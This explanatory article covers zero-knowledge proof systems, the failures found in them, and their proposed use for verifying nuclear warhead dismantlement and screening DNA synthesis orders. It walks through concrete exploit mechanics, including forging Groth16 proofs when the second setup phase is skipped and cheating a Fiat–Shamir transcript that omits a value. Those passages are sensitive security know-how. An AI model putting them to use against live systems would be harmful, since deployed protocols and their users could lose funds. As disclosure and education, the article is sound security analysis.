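One kind of polynomial commitment uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for addition. A point can hide a number, much as Schnorr's public key hides an exponent. In a setup step, someone picks a secret number *s*, publishes points that hide *s*, *s*², *s*³ and so on, and then destroys *s*. Without knowing *s*, the prover can combine these points into one that hides its polynomial's value at *s*.

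To show that 4*X* + 6 equals 26 at *X* = 5, the prover subtracts 26 and divides by *X* − 5. The result is exactly 4, because 4*X* − 20 = 4(*X* − 5). A wrong value would leave a remainder. The prover commits to the quotient, and the verifier checks the multiplication at the hidden point *s* with a pairing, an operation on curve points that can test products of hidden numbers. Anyone who knew *s* could cheat, since the equation only has to hold at that one point.

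The other common kind needs only hashes. The prover calculates the polynomial's values at many points and publishes their Merkle root. It must also show that these values come from a polynomial of limited degree, since a Merkle tree can hold any numbers. The usual test, called FRI, repeatedly halves the number of terms by combining the polynomial's even and odd powers with a random challenge. For instance, with *Z* = *X*², 1 + 2*X* + 3*X*² + 4*X*³ splits into 1 + 3*Z* and 2 + 4*Z*, and the challenge 5 combines them into 11 + 23*Z*. Twenty halvings reduce a polynomial with a million terms to a constant.

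The verifier spot-checks each halving at a few dozen random positions, which is enough because a table far from every polynomial of the right degree is wrong in many places.

### The main families

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) combines these parts into one short message. The most widely used pairing-based system is Groth16, named after the cryptographer Jens Groth and the year 2016. Its proofs are 128 bytes long however long the computation is, according to *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, an article by zkSecurity, a company that audits such systems.

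Groth16 needs a trusted setup with two phases. The first produces general parameters that many circuits can share, and the second adapts them to one circuit. Anyone who kept the secret numbers used in the setup could forge proofs, so several people usually contribute randomness in turn. The setup is secure as long as at least one of them destroys their share. Newer pairing-based systems, such as PLONK, need only one setup for all circuits up to a certain size.

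STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge) are the best-known hash-based family. They need no secret setup, but their proofs are much longer because they contain many Merkle paths. If a verifier checks 50 positions in each of 20 tables, each half the size of the one before, the paths contain up to 50 × 210 hashes of 32 bytes, or 336,000 bytes. Real systems need fewer hashes because the paths overlap.

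With a zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, the programmer does not have to build a circuit. The zkVM's designers write the equations for a simple processor once, and the prover shows that every step in the program's execution trace follows from the one before.

SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct Labs, combines both families. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes how SP1 proved a run of several billion processor cycles. SP1 cut the run into pieces of about four million instructions and made a STARK proof for each. It then merged these proofs by proving that it had checked them, and wrapped the result in a Groth16 proof.

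| | Groth16 | STARK | SP1 with a Groth16 wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof size | 128 bytes | Often hundreds of kilobytes | A few hundred bytes |
| Prover's work | Curve arithmetic for every equation | Mostly hashing and field arithmetic | STARK proofs for every processor step, then the wrapper |
| Secret setup | Yes, for each circuit | None | Yes, for the wrapper |
| Large quantum computer | Could forge proofs | No known attack | Could forge the wrapper |

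The wrapper also provides the secrecy. Babbush and colleagues note that SP1's STARK proofs are not currently zero-knowledge, despite the "zk" in "zkVM".

A future quantum computer could break Groth16's soundness and forge new proofs, but it could not extract secrets from old ones, because Groth16 has perfect zero knowledge. A verifier would then need evidence that a proof was made before such machines existed.

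### A proof about a secret quantum circuit

Google used SP1 to prove a discovery that it did not want to publish. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies protect their users' money with elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could break that protection. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had designed quantum circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, that needed fewer resources for the attack. Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that they wanted to let others verify the threat without showing attackers how to carry it out. They also feared that estimates without evidence could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

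Babbush and colleagues proved only that they have a circuit, with a published hash, that correctly adds points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve for 9,024 test inputs. The circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation. A similar proof covers a circuit with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

The program inside the zkVM derived the test inputs by hashing the circuit, so the prover could not choose easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most about a 2^−130 chance of passing all 9,024 tests. So many tests are needed because the prover works alone. With only 300, a cheating prover whose circuit failed on 1% of inputs could make small changes to it until a version passed, after about 20 attempts.

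The full attack repeats the addition 28 times. Babbush and colleagues estimate that it would take at most 90 million gates using the circuit with fewer qubits, and that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run it in minutes. The zero-knowledge proof does not cover these figures, which follow from published theory and assumptions about future hardware.

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), published by the security company Trail of Bits about two weeks after the announcement, presented a forged proof that Google's original verifier accepted. The forgery claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The cryptography was sound, but the program that tested the circuit had bugs. It did not check that the code for each operation was valid, and certain invalid codes made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it, which happened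 almost six million times in the forged circuit. The program also allowed an operation to use the same qubit as input and output, which could reset the qubit to zero. A quantum circuit cannot erase information in this way, so the forger could pass off an ordinary circuit as a quantum one.

Babbush and colleagues have since patched the program, and Trail of Bits says that their scientific claims are unaffected. Its researcher found the bugs only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for running it. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from experts in the subject to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. In this case, the proof replaced trust in Google's quantum physicists with trust in a program that outsiders could inspect.

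The secret did not last long. Gidney, one of Google's coauthors, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits requiring similar resources about two months later. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney thinks that researchers who announce a secret solution draw people to the problem, reveal that it can be solved, and show criminals whom to threaten. He now favours open publication.

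### Where the proof systems fail

Other failures occur in the proof system itself, and many come from applying Fiat–Shamir badly. The sum-check example shows how. To save space, in some systems the prover sends only the constant term of each line, because the verifier can work out the slope from the claim. An honest prover would then send 6 and 8 instead of 4*X* + 6 and 10*Y* + 8.

Suppose the hash covers these two numbers but omits the claimed sum. A cheat sends 10 and 20, and the hash again happens to give the challenges 5 and 7. The cheat chooses the sum, *S*, only after seeing these challenges. The verifier reconstructs the first line as 10 + (*S* − 20)*X*, which gives 5*S* − 90 at 5. The second line starts at 20 and has slope 5*S* − 130, so it gives 35*S* − 890 at 7. The cheat needs this to equal 78 modulo 101, and solving for *S* gives 19. The verifier therefore accepts 19 as the sum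 of 3, 3, 4 and 6, although the correct sum is 16.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports mistakes of this kind in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each, the prover could change some value after learning the challenges and then solve equations to make a false result pass. The developers have fixed all six, typically with one or two lines of code.

OtterSec, a security firm, gives several reasons why the mistake recurs. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave the hashing to the programmer. In a system with several layers, the programmer of each layer may assume that another layer does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are tempted to leave values out. Ordinary tests do not reveal the omission because they run an honest prover.

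Jolt later turned out to have a different flaw, which zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* explains. Jolt's verifier accepted the prover's next claim without checking that it matched the previous polynomial's value at the challenge. In the worked example, this would let the prover replace 26 with any number.

Proofs can also fail because the circuit lacks an equation. Without the equations for the bits, the circuit for 77 would accept 2 and 89. A 2019 case involved a library for Circom, a language for writing circuits. A programmer had typed "=" instead of "<==", so the circuit calculated a value but did not constrain it. zkSecurity says the bug could have let thieves drain Tornado Cash, a service for anonymous payments.

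The first two known attacks on live zero-knowledge circuits, in 2026, had a simpler cause. Both projects used Groth16 and had skipped the second phase of the setup. Simplified, the Groth16 verifier checks the equation

*A* × *B* = *α* × *β* + *x* × *γ* + *C* × *δ*

where *A*, *B* and *C* make up the proof, *x* encodes the public statement, and the Greek letters come from the setup. All of them stand for numbers hidden in curve points. The setup software first gives *γ* and *δ* the same placeholder value, and the second phase is supposed to randomise *δ*. If nobody runs it, a forger can copy *A* = *α* and *B* = *β* from the public key and set *C* = −*x*. The last two terms cancel, and the proof passes for any statement.

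An attacker used this to empty Veil, a pool for private payments, with 29 fraudulent withdrawals of 0.1 ether each. At the other project, a lottery called Foom, well-meaning hackers removed tokens worth roughly $1.4 million before a thief could. zkSecurity admits that one of its own clients could have made the same mistake, because audits often leave out the deployment.

### An attack on the method itself

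All these failures involve a mistake by someone, but *How to Prove False Statements*, published in 2025 by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, attacks Fiat–Shamir even when programmers follow the standard recipe. It describes programs for which a prover can pass off false results in a kind of proof system used in practice, whichever hash function the system uses. The attack works because a real hash function, unlike a random oracle, is itself a program, so the program being proved can run it and calculate the challenge in advance.

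Cryptographers had known since 2003 that such failures were possible for artificial protocols. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses the new result in *how to prove false statements part 2* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2025), and warns that idealised models of hash functions can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in reality. But Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), calls the paper exciting in theory but the situations still highly contrived, and does not expect real-world attacks from it.

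The result matters most when the prover supplies the program, because the prover could hide the attack in it. If a laboratory and a regulator agree on a simple program to compare sequences, and the regulator can read it, the laboratory has much less opportunity to hide an attack.

### Machine-checked proofs

One response to these bugs is to have a computer check a mathematical proof that the code is correct. zkSecurity, for example, is developing a framework for circuits in Lean, a language for writing such proofs and checking every step. Unlike tests, which try a limited number of inputs, a proof in Lean can cover every value that a dishonest prover might choose. Attempting one would have exposed the missing constraint in the Circom library, if someone had correctly stated what the circuit was meant to do.

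The guarantee does not rule out bugs outside the code it covers. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (Singh, 2026) describes three bugs in LeanMultisig, a system with a formally verified circuit. The bugs were in the Fiat–Shamir code around the circuit, and one let a prover reuse an old proof for a different public input. Bugs in library code can also undermine a sound system. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* reports that an AI auditor found a critical bug in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The proving system was not at fault, but any program that used the library to check pairings would accept false ones.

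A machine-checked proof also depends on its specification. A proof that SP1 executes programs correctly would not have stopped the forgery against Google, because SP1 did execute the program correctly. Someone would have had to specify that the program must reject irreversible operations and count every gate, and then prove that it did both.

Later code changes can invalidate an audit or a machine-checked proof. Axiom found a soundness bug in a verifier made by the company StarkWare. A rewrite had introduced the bug in June 2026, about eleven months after the version that zkSecurity had audited. The rewrite had removed a check that the audit relied on. Anyone who relies on an audit or a proof should confirm that they are running the version it covers, for instance by comparing the hash of the code.

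## Tying a proof to a physical object: the case of nuclear warheads

Even when the proof system and its code are correct, a proof cannot show that the committed data match the physical world. Researchers in nuclear arms control have worked on this problem since at least 2012, because a state that says it is dismantling a warhead has to convince an inspector of this without revealing how the warhead works.

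### Proofs about warhead records

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a purely digital system called a "Warhead Passport". Each time a state moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it records the time, place, operation, crew and some component details, along with the hash of that warhead's previous record. It sends the other state a Merkle root of these fields and a Groth16 proof that the new record follows from the old one under the treaty's rules. For example, a rule might require a certain rail journey to take 72 to 80 hours. The other state can later pick one of these Merkle roots and ask the owner to open some of the fields it commits to.

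The United States and Russia do not trust each other's hash functions, so each hash in the system joins the output of an American function to that of a Russian one. A state would have to break both functions to alter an old record. Secrecy also depends on both, because a flaw in either function that revealed its input would expose the record.

The proofs can all be valid while the records mislead the other state in one of three ways:

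- **A false record.** The passport places a warhead in a Texas depot when it is really on a submarine.
- **An omitted record.** The state never enters twenty of its warheads, and every proof about the others is still valid.
- **A true record of the wrong object.** A sealed container did reach the dismantlement plant on the stated day, but it holds a mock-up.

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any such system relies on accurate data. They would use the inventory databases that both states already run, and argue that the states have strong reasons to keep these accurate. A wrong entry could lead to a lost weapon, and a fake second database might contradict foreign satellite images. These are good reasons to expect few accidental errors, but they seem weaker against deliberate omission, because a state could track a small hidden stock in a separate file.

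An inspector can catch a false record by asking the state to open its location field and then visiting that location. To find an omitted warhead, the inspector has to search places the records do not mention. The inspector can expose a mock-up only by examining the object itself, which is difficult because warhead designs are secret.

### Why inspectors cannot simply measure a warhead

Past treaties mostly avoided the problem. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, monitored warheads through the missiles and bombers that carry them. That method does not work for warheads in storage or waiting for dismantlement.

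Radiation measurements could show whether such an object is a real warhead, but they would also reveal its materials and shape. Since the 1990s, designers have usually proposed an information barrier, in which a computer analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain why neither side can easily trust such a machine. The host, the state that owns the warhead, needs to know that the machine leaks nothing. The inspector needs to know that the green light comes from a genuine measurement, although the host probably stores the machine between inspections and could tamper with it.

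The two sides also have to agree on what to measure. One approach is to check a few properties. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, confirmed only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium met a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within set limits. A host that knows the thresholds also knows which fakes would pass. The other approach is to compare each object in detail with a reference warhead, called a template. This is harder to fool but involves far more sensitive data. Glaser and colleagues designed a template method in which nobody records those data.

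### The protocol

Glaser and colleagues illustrate their idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing that number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob checks that the two totals match. If Alice had rigged one pair, it would escape inspection only one time in ten.

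In the warhead version, the buckets are neutron detectors called "bubble detectors". Each is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. Bubbles therefore accumulate from one exposure to the next without any electronics, and the host can put some bubbles in the tube in advance.

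Glaser and colleagues published the protocol in *Nature* in 2014. An earlier conference paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, gives these steps:

1. The inspector picks one or more reference warheads at random from deployment sites. The two sides seal them and the warheads to be checked in containers, and guard them on the way to the dismantlement plant.
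2. The two sides agree on a total, *N*max, which is roughly the number of bubbles a detector would record with no object in the beam.
3. The inspector announces which orientations of the object and which detector positions to measure.
4. The host works out how many bubbles a real warhead would produce at each position. It secretly preloads a pair of detectors with the number needed to bring that count up to *N*max, and covers them so that nobody can read the preload.
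5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
6. The host runs the neutron beam, and the two sides count the bubbles.

If the two objects are the same, every detector ends up with about *N*max bubbles. The image of the warhead never appears, because the preload is the exact complement of that image.

### One detector in numbers

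Suppose *N*max is 10,000 and the reference warhead produces 3,000 bubbles at one position. The host preloads 7,000, so the total is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 100. If the test object lets through 10% more neutrons, it produces 3,300 bubbles and the total rises to 10,300, three standard deviations too high.

A cheating host could give the fake its own preload of 6,700. But the host has to prepare both detectors before it knows where the inspector will put them:

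| | Detector preloaded with 7,000 | Detector preloaded with 6,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead (adds 3,000) | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| Fake (adds 3,300) | 10,300 | 10,000 |

Half the time, the inspector makes the swap the host feared, and both totals come out wrong. The host could compromise by preloading 6,850 in both detectors, which puts each total only 150 off. A single detector would probably not expose the cheating. But if a hundred detectors behind the fake were all 150 too high, their sum would be 15,000 too high, and the standard deviation of that sum is only about 1,000.

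The preload must also vary randomly. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average, so a count that averages 3,000 has a standard deviation of about 55. If the host preloaded exactly 7,000 bubbles every time, the totals would average 10,000 but have a standard deviation of only 55. At a thinner part of the warhead that produces 6,000 bubbles, with exactly 4,000 preloaded, it would be about 77. An inspector who repeated the measurements could square these figures to recover the hidden counts. The host must therefore give the preload a variance of 7,000 in the first case and 4,000 in the second. The total variance is then 10,000 in both, so the inspector can't learn the counts from the noise.

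An inspector could have produced such results without measuring any warheads by drawing random numbers around 10,000, as a simulator does in the definition of zero knowledge. This holds only if the host is honest, because the totals for a fake differ from *N*max and reveal something about the objects. Glaser and colleagues regard this leak as the cheating host's own fault.

In their computer simulation, they replaced the tungsten rings in an unclassified test object with lead ones. With an *N*max of only 1,000 and a test that wrongly flagged 5% of valid objects, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99% of the time.

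### The 2016 experiment

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the protocol with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood to represent the warhead. A generator at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory sent 14-MeV neutrons through the cubes onto a row of seven preloaded bubble detectors. The team measured each pattern ten times and added up the counts, which gave an *N*max of 1,191.

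| Pattern under the hood | Probability that a matching object would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Below 10^−16 |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | At most 3 × 10^−16 |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching pattern gave the expected flat result. The first three fakes were obvious, but the last would have passed a test that rejects only results with a probability below 1%. The team suggests a stricter criterion or more measurements. The experiment shows that preloading works and that its noise behaves as the theory requires. It used only one orientation and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material, so it does not show how small a change inspectors could detect in a real warhead.

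### The Sandia review

Sandia National Laboratories, which develops US nuclear weapons, held a one-day exercise on the protocol in September 2014 with experts in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) praise the inspector's late choice of detectors, an approach they think could also be useful with other instruments. But they conclude that the method is not quite a zero-knowledge proof in the cryptographic sense.

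One reason is that a computer can repeat a round thousands of times, whereas each neutron measurement may take from tens of minutes to hours. If the inspector assigns whole arrays of detectors at once, a cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, so it takes five rounds to reduce that chance to about 3%. Marleau and colleagues asked whether testing ten objects together would be faster, and Philippe's team later calculated that it would. A host with nine fakes, one real reference and a matching preload for each would have a 10% chance that the only genuine preload landed on the reference. If it landed elsewhere, the host would still have a 10% chance of escaping, assuming the test missed 10% of mismatches. The host's total chance of escaping would be 19%, and a second independent round would reduce it to about 4%.

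Leaks are a more serious problem, because they can occur even when nobody cheats. If the object sits slightly out of line, its edges show up in the counts. If the beam stops early, the inspector sees part of the preload, and if it never starts, the inspector sees all of it. Small errors can also leak information over repeated runs. Suppose the beam always delivers 1% too few neutrons. The position that should gain 3,000 bubbles then averages a total of 9,970, and the one that should gain 6,000 averages 9,940. In a single run, a standard deviation of 100 hides the difference. After 100 runs, the averages have a standard deviation of 10, and the inspector can begin to tell thick parts of the warhead from thin ones.

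Both teams suggest shuffling the detectors before counting the bubbles, so that the inspector cannot tell which count belongs to which position. Marleau and colleagues caution that even the spread of the counts might reveal sensitive information.

Inspectors also want evidence that a measurement takes place at all. A host could present empty containers and detectors that would give a flat result anyway. The inspector could bring an object that ought to fail, but a failed comparison reveals part of the preload. The 2016 protocol partly addresses this problem by having both sides monitor the beam with their own instruments and letting the inspector take some detectors home and re-expose others after the test.

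Other objections are political. A host might fail a test on purpose to keep rivals guessing about its arsenal. Other states may also want evidence that the host and the inspector are not colluding, but an interactive zero-knowledge proof normally convinces only the verifier who took part.

### Is the reference warhead real?

The most important objection in the review is that a perfect comparison shows only that the objects are the same. They could all be empty containers. Marleau and colleagues saw no way to avoid using a reference warhead that the inspector already believes to be genuine. That warhead would have to be available at every later inspection, so the inspector would need to be sure for years that nobody had swapped it.

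Glaser and colleagues propose taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile, because a state that relies on its missiles has a strong reason to put real warheads on them. The reviewers reply that the host could have installed a fake on a missile in advance. They suggest that the inspector choose several deployed warheads at random and use the protocol to check that they match one another.

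This would make cheating much harder. Suppose the host has put identical fakes on 40 of its 400 missiles. The probability that five randomly chosen warheads are all fakes is less than 1 in 100,000, and a mixture of real and fake warheads would fail the comparison. Even with fakes on 360 missiles, the host would succeed only about 59% of the time, and it would have given up most of its deterrent.

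The argument is hard to apply to warheads that are no longer on any missile. A state that wants to dismantle an old type from storage may have no deployed example to compare it with, and Marleau and colleagues left open how to make the method work without a reference warhead at each inspection. When Princeton University (2016) announced the experiment, the unresolved questions it listed included how to choose and confirm the reference warhead, the custody of preloaded detectors, and the safety of firing neutrons at real warheads.

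### Trusting the instrument

Later tests have tried other ways to limit what the measurement reveals. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) demonstrated a method sensitive to isotopes as well as shape. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of certain energies especially strongly, so the pattern of missing neutrons identifies the material. To hide this pattern, the host puts a foil of undisclosed composition in the beam, and the inspector sees only the combined effect of foil and warhead. A real warhead and the reference still give matching results when measured with the same foil. Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that this is a zero-knowledge proof, because it aims to protect most of the useful information but not necessarily all of it.

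Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same physics in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, but removed digital electronics from the measurement. Slower neutrons reach the detector later, so their arrival time indicates their energy. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows, one for energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for comparison. In the test, highly enriched uranium stood in for the real warhead and depleted uranium for a fake. The ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations.

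The circuit has about 500 parts, all large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them ever carry the raw signal. A modern chip has millions of components, too many to check one by one. But the circuit's simplicity does not show that the rest of the equipment, including the detector, cables and neutron generator, can be trusted. Kowitt and colleagues tested only flat plates, not realistic shapes or plutonium.

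The procedure for checking the equipment comes from the 2019 work. The inspector supplies *n* copies of the instrument, the host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected malicious copy at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies, which is the chance that two rigged copies are exactly the two that survive. A single rigged copy would survive 20% of the time, so the 2% figure holds only if using the two copies interchangeably would expose a difference between them.

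### Evidence outside the prover's control

No treaty has used any of these methods. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. New START, which expired in February 2026, did not cover stored or tactical warheads.

The protocol is still relevant to other claims, because it works only as far as the inspector controls part of the process. If the host chose the reference, it could make every object a dummy. If it assigned the detectors, it could give each fake a matching preload, and if it alone monitored the beam, it could fill the detectors beforehand and skip the measurement. A proof about the physical world therefore needs evidence that the prover cannot arrange, such as a reading from an instrument both sides trust or a random choice by the verifier. A network tap in a data centre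 or a sample that an auditor takes from a laboratory freezer could serve the same purpose.

If a state had committed to its warhead passports, inspectors could spot-check them by choosing some at random and visiting the places they name. To find warheads with no record, inspectors would also need the right to visit places not listed in any passport.

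## Proposals for biology: DNA orders and laboratory work

States have agreed not to make biological weapons, but no inspectors check that they keep the agreement. Outsiders know mostly what a laboratory chooses to tell them, and it often has good reasons to keep quiet. A company that orders synthetic DNA may hope to patent the sequence. Scientists who have not yet published their work on a virus fear that a rival will publish first. People who try to prevent misuse also have reason to keep a complete list of dangerous sequences secret, because it would help an attacker.

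A regulator has good reason to ask whether a DNA supplier checked an order against the list of dangerous sequences, and a neighbouring state has good reason to ask what a vaccine plant really makes.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no system of inspections. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme.

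From 1995 to 2001, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to facilities. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. A visitor from a country with a competing industry could learn from a swab or a logbook which strain a company uses and how the company grows it.

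Cryptography might protect business information, but it does little against someone determined to cheat. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a biologist can grow a large stock from one vial without changing the official inventory.

For now, states send each other yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, which no international body checks. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D* (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sees a political opening to resume talks on verification after decades of stalemate. It argues that more transparency would make secret weapons programmes costlier and easier to detect, and would help against false accusations.

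### How SecureDNA screens an order

A working system already exists for the narrower question of whether an order for synthetic DNA contains part of a known hazard. Customers send a sequence as text to a company called a synthesis provider, which makes the molecule. Many providers first compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a free service launched in late 2022 by a foundation of the same name, lets them do this without showing anyone the order or receiving the list. SecureDNA describes both the list and the provider's queries as secrets the system must protect.

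Ordinary hashes would not protect customers' DNA orders or the list of hazardous sequences, because an attacker could test guesses by hashing every stretch of every published virus genome. SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that nobody can calculate without a secret key, and it gives the key to a group of servers instead of to the DNA synthesis providers.

The steps below use the same small numbers as the earlier example of Schnorr's protocol, with remainders modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11:

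1. The provider's software cuts the order into overlapping windows of 30 bases. An order of 3,000 bases has 2,971 of them, since a window can start at any base except the last 29.
2. It hashes each window to a number. Suppose one window gives 3.
3. It picks a random blinding exponent, 4, and sends the keyservers 3^4 = 81, which leaves remainder 12.
4. The keyservers raise 12 to their secret key, 5, and return 18.
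5. The software removes the blinding. Since 4 × 3 = 12 leaves remainder 1 modulo 11, raising to the power 3 undoes raising to the power 4, and 18^3 leaves remainder 13.
6. It sends 13 to a database server, which stores the hazards in the same transformed form and replies whether 13 is among them.

The result, 13, is 3^5, the window's hash raised to the key. The provider obtained it without learning the key, and the keyservers helped calculate it without learning the window. They cannot work out the window from the message 12, because a window with the hash 2 would have produced the same message if the blinding exponent had been 10. With a fresh random exponent for each window, every possible message is equally likely whatever the window contains, so even unlimited computing power would not help the keyservers identify the window.

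No single keyserver has the key either. The system splits it with a method named after Shamir, the coinventor of the Fiat–Shamir method. To split the key 5, someone draws a random line that has the value 5 at zero, such as 5 + 4*x*, and gives each server one point on it. Modulo 11, servers 1, 2 and 3 get the shares 9, 2 and 6. One point is not enough to work out anything about the line's value at zero, but any two determine it. The servers never need to combine their shares. Working modulo 23, server 1 raises 12 to the power 9 and returns 4, and server 2 squares 12 and returns 6. The provider then calculates 4² ÷ 6 and gets 18, as in step 4.

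The database server receives the transformed windows. Its operator cannot recover the sequences without the key, but can see when the same window appears twice. An operator who colluded with the operators of enough keyservers could transform a known genome and look for it among a company's orders. The secrecy of orders therefore depends on different organisations running the servers and not colluding.

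### A private lookup is not a proof

Cryptographers call this kind of calculation an oblivious pseudorandom function. It is "oblivious" because the servers calculate the function without learning the input, and "pseudorandom" because the outputs look random to anyone without the key.

Oblivious functions and zero-knowledge proofs share some mathematics, and both let parties use a secret without revealing it. But a zero-knowledge proof convinces a doubtful verifier of a claim, whereas SecureDNA gives a provider information about its own order and proves nothing to anyone else. A dishonest provider could screen a harmless sequence and then make a different one. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes this as one of the system's inherent limits. For that study, Sherman, Romanik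 Romano and colleagues reconstructed SecureDNA's two main protocols, partly from its source code. The protocols they describe use blinding, keyed hashes, encrypted connections and digital signatures, but no zero-knowledge proof.

There is a natural place for one. A provider needs to know that the keyservers used the right key, because a wrong key would make every hazard look harmless. SecureDNA has other safeguards against corrupt keyservers, but some oblivious functions solve the problem with a version of Schnorr's protocol. The server publishes 2^5, which is 9 modulo 23, and proves that the exponent that turns 2 into 9 also turns 12 into 18:

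- It picks the random number 3 and sends two first messages, 2^3 = 8 and 12^3, which leaves remainder 3.
- For the challenge 2, it answers 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, or 2 modulo 11.
- The provider checks that 2^2 equals 8 × 9^2 and that 12^2 equals 3 × 18^2. Both sides are 4 in the first equation and 6 in the second.

The same answer has to satisfy both equations, so with numbers of realistic size, a server that used different exponents would almost certainly fail. The proof reveals nothing about the key. The server is the prover and the provider is the verifier, so the proof still gives a regulator no evidence about the provider.

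### The test and the security review

SecureDNA's designers tested it on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers, equivalent to about 22,000 orders of 3,000 bases each. They measured how it performed in operation and how well it avoided false alarms.

False alarms matter because each order contains so many windows. If a harmless window had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the list, about 0.3% of 3,000-base orders would raise a false alarm. At one in 100,000, nearly 3% would, and someone would have to look into each case. Ordinary orders are good for measuring the false alarm rate but much less useful for estimating how many dangerous sequences the system would miss, because hardly any customer orders one.

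Sherman and colleagues examined whether the software around the cryptography is secure. Mathematicians had already proved the oblivious function secure in the abstract, but the written descriptions of the full system were too vague to analyse, so the team worked from about 64,000 lines of code. They modelled the protocols formally and had a program search for every way an attacker could combine the protocols' messages.

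The main problem was that a server could not be sure which provider it was talking to, although the designers meant the identity check to work in both directions. A corrupt server could pose as an honest provider that had contacted it and query the honest servers in that provider's name. This undermines the daily query limits, which are meant to stop anyone from reconstructing the hazard list by trying one sequence after another. The team demonstrated the attack on its own copy of the system.

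It also found that nothing tied the database's answer to the question. If a provider had reconnected in a certain way, an attacker could have swapped one answer for another and made a hazard look harmless. SecureDNA's software does not allow such reconnections, but a later change might have exposed the weakness.

Sherman and colleagues rate the risk from the first attack as low, because an attacker would first have to corrupt a server or its credentials and could learn only part of the list. Version 1.1.0 of the software uses their corrected identity check.

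The two sides disagreed about how much the list's secrecy matters. SecureDNA's team said that most known hazards already appear in public documents and the main concern is the few new ones. Sherman and colleagues replied that a much simpler design would work if the list did not have to be secret. They also pointed out that the list includes selected mutants of known hazards. SecureDNA changes the selection from time to time, and they said that knowing the current one would help someone evade screening.

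SecureDNA's team added that its main defence against such attacks is monitoring by people and by software that is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot assess this monitoring by reading the published code.

### A statement for a regulator to check

Version 1.1.0 also has an optional mode that gives the provider a signed receipt for each screening. The provider can keep the receipts in case someone later accuses it of not screening. But a receipt contains only a hash of the query, so the provider has to reveal the order to show an auditor which order the receipt belongs to. A zero-knowledge proof could let the provider show that the two match without revealing the order.

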